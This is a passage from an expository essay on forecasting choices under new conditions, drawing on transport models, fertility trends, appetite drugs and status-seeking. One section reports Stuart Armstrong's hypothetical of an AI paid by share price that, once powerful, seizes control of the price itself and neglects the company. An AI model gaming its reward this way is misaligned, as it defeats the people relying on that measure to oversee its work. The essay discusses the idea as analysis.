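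Train then dropped the four walkers from the sample, removed walking to BART from everyone else's options, and recalculated the shares. After rounding, his new shares match McFadden's for all four ways of travelling. The celebrated 6.3% forecast therefore appears to exclude walking to BART, the part that failed worst, and the researchers could exclude it only because they already knew how people had travelled. Train's recalculation is still a fair test of the rest of the model, which did well. It predicted that 5.3% of the remaining workers would get to BART by car, and 5.2% did.

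Train examined several possible causes of the error. One was the formula itself, which handles similar options badly. Suppose a commuter drives four days in five and takes the bus on the fifth, and a train line opens that matches the bus in every measured feature. The formula keeps the ratio between driving and the bus at four to one and gives the train the same share as the bus. It therefore predicts that public transport will rise from 20% of her trips to 33%, even though the train has no measured advantage over the bus. Train tried two models without this flaw. They overestimated public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so the flaw explained at most part of the error.

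Train found better evidence that walking to BART had some feature that no earlier way of travelling had. Many stations were surrounded by car parks, which are less pleasant to walk through than streets, but commuters did not weigh a minute's walk to BART significantly differently from a minute's walk to a bus. His list of features did not include whatever put them off walking to BART. The data on walking times also contained a mistake, because the researchers had adapted a simulation of the planned 1980 network and forgot to lengthen the walks when they removed bus lines that did not exist yet. Train thought this could explain why the model still predicted too many bus riders, though he called his conclusions tentative.

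Rail forecasts in general have a poor record. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes Don Pickrell's 1989 study of ten federally funded American projects, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) reports an average overestimate of 106% for 27 rail projects in several countries. These numbers don't measure extrapolation alone, because forecasters often want the railway built. McFadden thought the official BART forecast involved some boosterism as well as a loose use of gravity models.

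### Paying parents to keep children in school

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, officials randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls. Together with some smaller forms of aid, the payments came to about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of an average family's income.

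Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the effect of the payments using only families that had not received any. These families had never faced a change in the direct cost of schooling, so there was no trend to extend. But many children could work for wages, which varied between villages, and a family that sent a child to school gave up those earnings. The differences in forgone wages therefore provided information about how families might respond to a subsidy.

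A simplified case with one child shows why. A family has income $y$, the child could earn $w$, and the government offers a subsidy $s$ for attending school. The family then has $y+s$ to spend if the child studies and $y+w$ if the child works. Now take a family with no subsidy, an income of $y+s$, and a child who could earn only $w-s$. It too has $y+s$ if the child studies, and if the child works it has

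$$(y+s)+(w-s)=y+w.$$

A forecaster can predict how families will respond to a new subsidy by looking at unsubsidised families who have already faced the same choice. For example, a subsidised family with an income of 1,000 pesos, a possible child's wage of 300 and a subsidy of 200 faces the same choice as an unsubsidised family with an income of 1,200 pesos and a possible child's wage of 100.

In the full model, which is much more complicated, parents decide each year whether to have another baby and whether each older child will study, work or stay at home, taking later years into account. The model allows for three types of family with different preferences and earning power. It fitted the families without subsidies well in some ways and badly in others. For example, it overestimated the average wages of working girls by 28%. Still, its forecasts of the subsidy's effect came close to the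 experimental results, as the published article, Wolpin and Todd (2006), also reports.

To make their forecast, Todd and Wolpin assumed that parents would treat a peso from the government just like a peso their child had earned. Parents might not do so if, for instance, they felt that school money should go to the child. Todd and Wolpin could not relax this assumption without data from families already receiving the subsidy. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago relaxed it in a rival model, but they fitted that model to data from such families.

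Todd and Wolpin also describe mixed results from earlier tests of similar models. In one test, economists used data from before 1982 to predict how many of a firm's older workers would leave when it offered them a bonus to retire. A model of the workers' goals did better than a statistical summary of their past behaviour. In another test, a model of goals did better at forecasting which young men would later hold white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs.

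The BART and PROGRESA forecasts did well where the new option combined features that people had already chosen among. Commuters had traded time against money before BART existed, and Mexican parents had traded schooling against wages before the subsidy. The forecast for walking to BART was too high by a factor of twelve, apparently because that option had a feature that earlier choices didn't cover. Marta's dried mango presents the same problem, because nothing in her record shows how much she likes it. Even for familiar features, the forecaster has to assume that people still give them the same weight.

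### When people notice that the rules have changed

The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why a pattern in past behaviour may disappear once a government tries to use it. His best-known example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In 1958 A. W. Phillips had found in almost a century of British records that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

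Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued in the late 1960s that this would work only while inflation took people by surprise. Workers agree to wages based on the price rises they expect. If prices rise faster, labour becomes cheap for employers, who hire more people. In a simple version,

$$u = u^* - a(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $u$ is unemployment, $u^*$ is its usual level, $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect, and $a$ is the strength of the effect. Suppose the usual level is 6%, $a$ is one half, and everyone expects 2% inflation. If the government pushes inflation up to 6%, unemployment falls to 4%. But once people expect 6%, they ask for higher wages and unemployment returns to 6%, while inflation stays high.

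A forecaster who had only seen years in which people expected 2% inflation would have found a reliable relationship between inflation and unemployment, and predicted 4% unemployment for as long as inflation stayed at 6%. In the United States, inflation was about 5.5% and unemployment 3.5% in 1969. By 1975 they had risen to about 9% and 8.5%. A jump in oil prices caused part of the rise, so the decade was not a clean test, but it led most economists to stop trusting that the trade-off was stable.

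Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and know, then work out what they would do under the new policy. Todd and Wolpin similarly estimated parents' preferences and then changed the family budget in their model. This approach works only if preferences stay fixed while the policy changes, so it helps much less when a new condition lets people change their preferences.

### Preferences that depend on the question

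Psychologists have found that even with nothing new on offer, the weights can change with the way someone asks. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, in which they showed people pairs of bets like this one:

- Bet A gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet B gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

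A safer bet worth $3.95 on average was paired with a bet worth $3.94 that had a bigger prize. People choosing between such bets often took the safer one, but when they priced each bet separately, they often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A ranking inferred from their choices would contradict a ranking inferred from their prices.

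A popular explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected the result came from careless experiments. In 1979 they ran their own, with real money at stake, and the reversals persisted. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when they need one. The results don't show that all preferences are constructed this way. Few people would reverse their ranking of $4 and $16 because of how someone asked, and these two bets are hard to rank partly because they are worth nearly the same.

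A forecaster therefore has to know both the features of a new option and how people will encounter it. McFadden accepts that people's perceptions affect their choices and can be volatile, especially with unfamiliar options. Drivers, for example, pay more attention to parking charges than to the value their car loses with use. But he thinks simple forecasts often come out roughly right, because people learn rules that protect them from their own mistakes, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of trusting their eyes. This defence is convincing for commuting, which people do every day, but less so for choices they make only once and have no chance to learn from.

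### Language models as stand-ins for people

A recent approach doesn't require anyone to list the features in advance. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues created a model called Centaur by further training a language model made by Meta on written records of 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices in these experiments, which included gambling, learning and memory tasks.

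In their easiest test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict the choices of people whose records it had not seen, in experiments that it had. It did better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. They then changed the experiments. One kept a familiar task but replaced its spaceships with magic carpets, another offered three options in a task that had only two in the training data, and a third used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task missing from the training data. Centaur still predicted people's answers better than the original language model did. In all of these tests, the participants were people with ordinary desires in ordinary experiments.

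Critics have questioned whether Centaur predicts people by imitating how they think. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, found that it could recall more than 200 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced a task's instructions with one to always give a particular response, and Centaur often still predicted the answers people had given to the original task. This suggests that it may rely on patterns in the records that have little to do with understanding the task. Such a model could do well while new experiments contain the same patterns, then fail without warning when they don't.

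In the main tests, Centaur received a person's real choices up to some point and predicted the next one. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) had it generate a participant's choices by itself, and its behaviour differed systematically from that of real people. Someone forecasting life under new conditions faces this harder task, because there are no real choices yet to correct the forecast.

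Other researchers use language models to imitate particular individuals. In a 2024 preprint, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, then had it answer a standard social survey in each person's place. The model matched people's real answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. It had no access to these people's survey answers, but Americans had been answering the same questions for decades.

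Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, tested a wider range of questions by running 19 new studies on real people and on simulated versions built from detailed information about them. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their simulated versions' answers averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. Detailed personal information helped to predict how people differed from each other, but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answers or of the average answer.

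These models can combine far more features than McFadden could list, but they still learn from what people have done and written. A model used to forecast how many people would permanently switch off their hunger would have no record of anyone making that choice, only what people have written about the idea.

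## What happened to reproduction and eating when contraception, cheap food and appetite drugs arrived?

Contraception let people have sex without having children, and sweeteners let them taste sweetness without the calories. Appetite drugs go further and weaken the drive to eat itself. The argument against extrapolation relies on this kind of separation between a drive and its usual result, and it has already happened with both reproduction and eating. We can therefore ask what someone in, say, 1900, who knew only the earlier record, would have predicted correctly.

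### Why people want sex and children

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but people don't simply want to spread their genes. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines creatures who want only that. They would have sex only to reproduce, and eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce. If sweets began to harm their chances of reproducing, they would stop eating them.

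He argues that humans aren't like this because reward evolved long before reasoning. Animals that couldn't work out that eating fat in autumn would help them survive the winter and mate in spring could still learn to seek out whatever felt good at the time, so selection favoured brains that found fat, sugar and sex rewarding. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Replacing those rewards with a single wish to spread genes would have meant rebuilding the brain, and natural selection works by small changes. Besides, nobody had a clear idea of genetic fitness until the twentieth century. People therefore have many separate drives, which keep operating whether or not they still lead to children.

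This account explains why people adopted contraception without feeling that they were missing the point of sex. It doesn't predict how many children they would have, because affection for children is one of the drives on Yudkowsky's list.

The writer Kaj Sotala thinks that people often draw the wrong lesson from this history. They say that evolution "optimised" humans for genetic fitness and that contraception then broke the connection, usually as a warning about how AI training could go wrong. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, replies that fitness was never the target. He asks readers to imagine someone breeding pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies of a colour gene, 48 have one pale and one dark copy, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group reproduce, three quarters of the second and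 half of the third. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The fitness of each version is then

$$\frac{5400}{120} = 45 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5.$$

These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. It would be strange to say he was breeding for fitness, since whatever he selected would have had the higher number. Sotala argues that the same is true in nature, where the favoured trait keeps changing. Factory soot once made dark moths harder for birds to see, and pale moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner.

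One commenter answered that the breeder differs from the birds because he can pick any colour he likes, while in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths to survive and reproduce. On this view, reproduction explains the changes better than colour does. That seems right as an account of evolution, but it makes little difference to predicting what people will do, since both sides agree that people inherited particular drives, not a general wish to spread their genes.

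Sotala's other point, which matters more for forecasting, is that sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. People also had to want children and want to care for them, and they have always weighed these desires against other things. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, according to which the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, fieldworkers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers on the move had to carry their small children and had fewer of them, while farmers could put children to work and had more. On this view, contraception is a gentler way for people to do what they have long done, which is limit how many children they raise. Sotala adds Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers.

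The comparison with foragers explains the direction of the change in birth rates but not its size. Anthropologists have counted nearly five births per woman among the !Kung of southern Africa and about six among the Hadza. Perhaps two in five forager children died before adulthood, so the number who survived was closer to that in a modern family, but still far above the one child or fewer now typical of several countries. Sotala's account, like Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, can also fit almost any birth rate after the fact, because nobody has specified the unchanging rule by which people supposedly weigh children against everything else.

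In a reply to the commenter, Sotala accepts that drives keep operating even when their effect on reproduction changes. He rejects the stronger claim that people now behave in ways completely divorced from what selection favoured, because most people still want children. He cites a 2022 poll in which only 22% neither had children nor wanted any. This is a good answer about individuals, but it is less reassuring about population size, because a population in which nearly everyone wants a child and stops at one will halve with each generation.

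### How many children people have, and how many they want

Family sizes began to fall long before modern contraception. White American women had about seven children on average in 1800 and about half as many in 1900, and French families had been shrinking for over a century by then. People limited births through withdrawal, abstinence, late marriage and abortion. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States only in 1960. In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett argued that most of the difference in birth rates between countries reflected how many children women said they wanted, and that the supply of contraceptives had little separate effect.

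The usual measure of childbearing is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a single year's birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The rate was below 2.1 in more than half of all countries and areas, according to UN News (2024). Where few children die, a population needs a rate of roughly 2.1 to replace itself.

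World fertility may now have fallen below replacement too. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate a world fertility rate of at most 2.19 children per woman in 2026. They put the replacement level at about 2.20, because more children die in some countries and the ratio of boys to girls varies. The gap is smaller than the likely error, as they acknowledge. They also estimate rates well below replacement for 2025 in countries that are not especially rich: 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico.

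South Korea's fertility rate was the lowest in the world in 2023, at 0.72 children per woman, but it has since recovered a little. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 0.8 for 2025, and The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports 0.9 for the third quarter of 2026. Officials credit more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. Having more people in their thirties can explain the rise in births, but it shouldn't change the fertility rate much, because the rate adjusts for the number of women at each age.

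A low rate in a single year can exaggerate how small families will end up, because women who postpone a birth lower this year's rate even if they have the child later. In 2025 there were 21.2 births per 1,000 South Korean women aged 25 to 29, 73.1 among those aged 30 to 34 and 52.1 among those aged 35 to 39. Each woman spends five years in each group, so these ages contribute

$$5 \times \frac{21.2 + 73.1 + 52.1}{1000} \approx 0.73$$

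children to the total of 0.8. Since 2020 the rate for women in their late twenties has fallen by almost a third, and the rate for women in their late thirties has risen by almost a quarter. Some of the missing births were therefore late rather than lost, though nowhere near enough to bring the country back to replacement.

South Koreans say they would like more children than they have. The Straits Times' *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* cites a 2024 government survey in which people's ideal number of children averaged 1.89, more than twice that year's fertility rate of 0.75. But this ideal is a stated preference that leaves out the constraints people face. Someone who would like two children in a large flat with a secure job may prefer one child, or none, in the flat and job she actually has, so her answer and her behaviour can both be sincere. The survey would predict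 births only if housing and careers stopped limiting family size, and nobody has observed South Koreans under those conditions.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated births. In 2024, the United Nations put the chance that world population would peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier, because births in some very large countries had fallen faster than it expected. South Korea's government, by contrast, underestimated births. Even its optimistic projection had the fertility rate reaching only 0.75 in 2025 and 0.80 in 2026.

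A forecaster in 1900 would have been right to predict that people would go on having sex, that most would want children, and that parents would love the ones they had. From the trend in France and the United States, she could also have predicted smaller families in rich countries. A follower of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when food is plentiful, would have done much worse, since births fell furthest where food was abundant. But the trend would not have led her to expect the baby boom, when the American fertility rate rose above 3.5 children per woman in the late 1950s, or that Thailand would one day have a lower rate than France.

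### Could small families be good for reproduction after all?

One could still argue that people who have few children are maximising their descendants. They can spend more on each child, and those children might do so well that they leave more descendants in the long run. A couple whose two children each have three children has six grandchildren, two more than a couple whose four children each have one.

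Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested in 2012 whether having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations. They used records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. People who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Descendants of smaller families did have advantages in education and income that lasted across four generations, and these were greatest in families that were already well off.

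Sweden in the twentieth century had little hunger and few child deaths. In a famine, wealth might save enough children to change the result. But most people in rich countries have lived under conditions like Sweden's, and for those conditions the study is strong evidence against the defence. It fits much better with the idea that parents want their children to do well, or want the family to keep its standing, and accept having fewer descendants in exchange.

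The other defence is that people today have too few children to maximise reproductive success by any measure, but that this will correct itself. Before contraception, a strong sex drive could lead to a large family whether or not the parents wanted one. Now the people with the most children tend to be those who want large families. If their children inherit that wish, through genes or upbringing, each generation will contain more people who share it.

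In a 2019 paper, Jason Collins and Lionel Page added this effect to the United Nations' projections. The standard method assumes that low birth rates settle around a long-term average. In their version, birth rates in rich countries rise instead, because people from large families make up a growing share of the population and partly share their parents' tendency to have many children. They concluded that world population was unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future.

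This effect could be strong, but it depends on how many daughters have families as large as their mothers'. Suppose, as an invented example, that one woman in ten belongs to a group whose members have 3 children each, and all other women have 1.3, for an average of 1.47. Half of the children are girls, and everyone survives. If every daughter follows her mother, the group makes up 20% of women after one generation, 37% after two and 58% after three, by which time the average is 2.28 and the population is growing again. If instead half of the group's daughters leave in each generation and have small families like everyone else, the group's share rises slowly towards 12% and levels off, and the average never rises above 1.5.

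So birth rates depend a lot on how many children keep their parents' way of life. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist made a similar point in 2014 with a more general model, in which people pick up lifestyles from their parents and from the rest of society. The similarity between parents and children pushes birth rates up over time, but they can stay low if new lifestyles with small families keep appearing and children from large families keep adopting them.

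Recent history doesn't look much like a recovery. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5. This is weak evidence against Collins and Page, because twenty years is less than one generation and the effect they describe takes several. But it does show that a rise lasting some years, like South Korea's, is a poor reason to expect a permanent one.

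In Collins and Page's model, birth rates recover because different people are born, while a woman who wants one child goes on wanting one child. So even if they are right, their result does not support the claim that people will want large families whatever happens. The model also assumes that parents pass on their tendencies in the usual way, which may stop being true if they screen embryos or if their children can alter their own wish for a family.

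### Did contraception preserve what people valued?

In an online exchange with Alex Turner, another AI researcher, Armstrong used contraception as an example. He thought people's earlier values seemed to combine having children with enjoying sex, and that contraception had let them keep the enjoyment without having children. He compared this to an AI that manages a company and is rewarded when the share price rises. While the AI is weak, it can raise the share price only by improving the company. Once it is powerful enough, it takes control of the share price and neglects the company.

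Most people today would say that contraception left their true values intact, though some still object to it strongly. Armstrong doubts that this judgement means much, because the people making it already live with contraception. He suspects that people surveyed before contraception existed would have given very mixed answers, especially if childbirth had already become safe, because fear of dying in labour would no longer have been a reason to want contraception. He thinks people look back at whichever values survived the change and call those their true values.

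Turner disagreed about what had happened. He thinks people come to want sex and want children through different experiences that reinforce each desire separately. If so, there was no single bundle to break, and nobody seized control of a reward the way the manager did. He also thinks some process in human learning explains why people usually adapt well when their concepts stop fitting the world, and that researchers should study it. Armstrong agreed that people adapt quite well, but questioned whether they keep the same values when they do, or adjust them and preserve only part of the originals.

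Turner's account of the desires is more convincing. Infertile couples kept having sex before the pill existed, and people adopted children, so the desire for sex and the desire for children were already separable. Armstrong's question remains open, though, because people in 1900 also had values about what sex was for. The bishops of the Anglican Communion condemned artificial contraception in 1908 but accepted it in some circumstances in 1930. The Catholic Church reaffirmed its ban in 1968 and keeps it today. An Anglican bishop in 1930 could say that the Church had understood its own values better, and his predecessor could have said that it had abandoned them. We can't determine which of them was right from facts about the sex drive or the love of children.

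One part of Armstrong's charge of relabelling can be checked against what people wrote before they could get contraception. In 1928 the American campaigner Margaret Sanger published *Motherhood in Bondage*, a collection of letters from women who begged her for ways to avoid another pregnancy. Many of them already had several children and loved them. Contraception gave these women something they already wanted, so it would be wrong to say that they merely relabelled what survived. The letters can't show how common such wishes were, because they came from people who had sought Sanger's help and she chose them to support her cause.

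A forecaster in 1900 could have concluded from letters like these that many married women would use a safe and reliable contraceptive. The forecaster would have found it much harder to predict that most people who had been taught that contraception was wrong would come to think it harmless.

### Eating when food is cheap and easy

Eating has changed less than reproduction in one respect, because people still need food to live. Some old predictions about eating have also held up well. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel observed that richer households spend more on food in total but a smaller share of their money. American households spent over 40% of their budgets on food in 1901 and spend about 13% now.

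Most people in 1900 did heavy physical work and had limited money for food, so their weight was a poor guide to what they would eat without those limits. An observer could naturally have assumed from the historical record that people with enough food would eat about as much as they needed. By 2022, about 890 million adults were living with obesity, according to the World Health Organization. The kind of food that became cheap may be part of the reason.

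Kevin Hall and colleagues tested this in 2019 at a research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. Twenty adults lived there for four weeks. They ate mostly ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks, chicken nuggets and sweetened cereal) for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, served far more than anyone needed, and told people to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

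People ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet, roughly a fifth of their usual intake. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other. They rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so liking the ultra-processed food more doesn't seem to explain why they ate more of it.

Several features could explain the result. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, which may have given their bodies less time to register fullness. The food, excluding drinks, also had more calories per gram. Protein may also have played a part, because people ate more fat and carbohydrate but almost exactly the same amount of protein. Some biologists think that people tend to eat until they have had a certain amount of protein, however many other calories come with it. Someone who stops eating after 100 grams of protein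 (400 calories) will eat 2,500 calories in all if protein makes up 16% of her calories and about 2,860 if it makes up 14%.

Before ultra-processed food existed, these accounts of appetite were hard to tell apart because slow eating, bulky food and a steady supply of protein often went together. Hall's trial compared the diets but did not isolate all of their features, so it shows that people ate more on the ultra-processed diet but not why. It was also short, and the participants had free meals and little to do.

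A British trial by Samuel Dicken and colleagues, published in 2025, lasted longer and let people eat at home. Participants received eight weeks of minimally processed food and eight weeks of ultra-processed food, and both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. They lost about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. So cheap processed food doesn't make weight gain inevitable, even though it seems to affect how much people eat without their noticing any change in what they like.

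### Sweetness without the sugar

The test case for the invented table of honey, berries and roots was a sugar-free drink, and real people have faced that choice for well over a century. A chemist discovered saccharin in 1879, and by 1900 poor families and manufacturers were using it as a cheap substitute for sugar. It sold well enough for Germany to restrict it to pharmacies in 1902. An observer in 1900 would therefore have had an easier job than the aliens in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, because she could see people buying sweetness without calories.

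Sweetness clearly has some appeal of its own. It is harder to tell from sales whether people eat more to make up for the missing calories. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, Janne de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 children a small drink every day for eighteen months. Half got a sugary drink containing about 100 calories, and half got a sugar-free version that tasted much the same. The sugar-free group gained about a kilogram less, so those children cannot have fully made up for the missing calories by eating more at other times. About a quarter of the children dropped out, which makes the exact figure less certain.

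Experiments on mice suggest that calories matter too, even when mice can't detect them by taste. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues let mice choose between water with sugar and water with a calorie-free sweetener. At first the mice drank similar amounts. Within two days they drank almost only the sugar water, and the researchers traced this to a signal from the gut to the brain. Mice that could not taste sweetness learned the same preference. In the table's terms, the weight on sweetness was neither one nor zero, and the mice needed some experience of the new drink before their choices reflected this.

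Unlike mice, people know what calories are, and many buy diet drinks to avoid them. Energy is probably what made sweetness worth tasting in the first place, but for these buyers it is a reason to avoid a food. Our observer in 1900 would have been right to predict a market for sweetness without sugar, but its main attraction then was its low price. She would probably not have guessed that rich people would one day pay as much for a drink with no food value as for a sugary one.

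Sweeteners may not help people control their weight. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using them for this purpose because longer observational studies had not found the small benefit seen in short trials. The longer studies are hard to interpret, since people who are already gaining weight are more likely to switch to diet drinks.

### Drugs that turn hunger down

Contraceptives and sweeteners change what follows from satisfying a drive, but GLP-1 drugs weaken the drive itself. They imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and reduce appetite partly through the brain and partly by slowing the stomach. Doctors first prescribed them for diabetes, and American regulators approved semaglutide, the best known, for weight loss in 2021. In a November 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, 12% of adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug and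 18% said they had ever taken one. Both figures include people treating diabetes.

The drugs reduce people's desire for food as well as helping them resist it. John Blundell and colleagues gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve. When allowed to eat freely, the participants took in 24% fewer calories on semaglutide than on the placebo. They also reported less hunger, fewer cravings and more control over their eating, and they showed less liking for fatty food. Because their preferences had changed, a forecast based on a complete record of their earlier meals would overestimate how much they ate on the drug.

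Appetite drugs may also change desires that users didn't mean to change. Users had often said that they lost interest in alcohol, and in 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues reported a small trial with 48 people who had alcohol use disorder and were not seeking treatment. After nine weeks, those on low doses of semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on the days when they drank, but they didn't drink on fewer days. An earlier and larger trial of a related drug, exenatide, found no overall reduction in heavy drinking, so the effect on alcohol is much less certain than the effect on food. If the effect is real, the desires for food and alcohol depend on some of the same mechanisms, and a person who tries to change one desire can't assume that the others will stay the same.

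Many people soon stop taking appetite drugs. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) followed about 125,000 American adults who had started one, and found that 47% of those with diabetes and 65% of those without it had stopped within a year. If we treat stopping as a revealed preference, this might suggest that most people who tried being less hungry preferred their usual level of hunger.

The details point to other reasons. People with higher incomes were less likely to stop, as one would expect if many people stopped because of the price, and people with bad stomach trouble were more likely to. Those who had lost more weight tended to continue. More than a third of the people without diabetes who stopped went back on the drug within a year. Some people may well have missed looking forward to dinner, but that wouldn't show up in prescription records. A good test would be to offer the drug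 free, in a form without side effects, and see who still gave it up.

Appetite returns when people stop taking GLP-1 drugs. In an extension of one large trial, participants regained two thirds of the weight they had lost in the year after they stopped taking semaglutide. Taking the drug is therefore a fairly cautious choice, since it is reversible, has to be renewed every week, and leaves users eating about three quarters of what they ate before. It also isn't clear how many users want to be less hungry for its own sake. Most want to weigh less or control diabetes, and some might prefer a drug that did this without affecting their appetite. Others already wanted to desire food less. They describe constant, unwanted thoughts about food, which they call "food noise", and are glad to be rid of them. The popularity of GLP-1 drugs is thus good evidence that many people will weaken a basic drive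 to get something else they want, but very little evidence about how many would eliminate their hunger permanently.

William Banting's pamphlet on how he had lost weight was a bestseller in the 1860s, and by the 1890s doctors were giving thyroid extract to patients who wanted to be thinner, despite its dangers. From this, someone in 1900 could have predicted that well-fed people would buy almost any treatment that promised to make them slim. She would probably have expected them to keep fighting their hunger, as Banting's readers had to. Far more people then worried about getting enough to eat, so she would have had little reason to think that one American adult in eight would take a drug that reduced their appetite.

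## Does status-seeking carry over to new settings?

Status-seeking is the strongest example of a human motive that survives change. Contraception separated sex from children, and appetite drugs can weaken hunger, but people seem to pursue status in offices and on internet forums as eagerly as their ancestors did in small bands. Whether this is the same motive in each setting depends partly on what counts as status.

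### Rank by threat and rank by admiration

People defer to some individuals out of fear and to others out of admiration. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich call rank based on aggression or threats *dominance*, and rank that people freely grant to someone with valued skills or knowledge *prestige*. An employee who obeys a hated boss to keep his job is responding to dominance, while a young surgeon who copies a colleague she admires is responding to prestige. The same person can have both, because an admired leader attracts followers who can help punish opponents.

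Many animals have dominance hierarchies, and biologists explain them with a simple game. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 4 points. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the food or losing 10 points to injury, for an average of −3. If both hold back, they share the food and get 2 each. If only one is willing to fight, it takes all 4. Suppose every animal follows the rule that the first to arrive will fight and the latecomer gives way. Each arrives first half the time, so it averages 2 and never gets hurt. Among such animals, one that always fought would average 0.5 and one that always held back would average 1, so both would do worse by breaking the rule. Arriving first has nothing to do with strength, so even an arbitrary sign can settle who defers to whom.

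Prestige probably became important as people came to depend on learning from each other. Zeng and colleagues argue that people defer to a skilled hunter in exchange for the chance to spend time with him and learn what he knows. Many foraging societies also punish bullies, starting with criticism and ridicule and sometimes ending in execution.

Some researchers conclude that coercion now plays little or no part in human status. Zeng and colleagues disagree, pointing out that babies under a year old use size and strength to predict who will get their way. This is good evidence that people readily recognise dominance, but it doesn't show that they want it for themselves. The case for a lasting desire for prestige is much stronger.

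### Is the desire for respect universal?

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews research from psychology, economics and several other fields. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone, which is close to prestige. Status differs from power, because a boss who got his job through his uncle can fire people who don't respect him. It also differs from being liked, because someone can love a friend without looking up to her.

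"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?" (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) calls a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, if it drives many kinds of behaviour, if it isn't merely a means to satisfy another motive, and if it appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. The paper concludes that the desire for status meets all four conditions.

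Researchers who followed business students from university into their first jobs found that the students' happiness rose and fell with their standing among the people around them. A review of 208 experiments found that people released far more of the stress hormone cortisol when others might judge them badly than when they did a hard task in private or heard sudden loud noises.

People also give up money for status. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would forgo a raise for a more impressive job title. That is only a stated preference, but researchers have also offered people in five countries a real choice between money and applause. People in all five gave up money for applause, though the amount varied by country. Applause in a laboratory is unlikely to lead to a promotion or a marriage, so this is fairly good evidence that people want regard for its own sake.

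A desire to be liked doesn't fully explain status-seeking. Asking for help tends to make others like us, yet people often avoid it because they don't want to look incompetent. Respect also predicted happiness even after researchers accounted for how accepted people felt.

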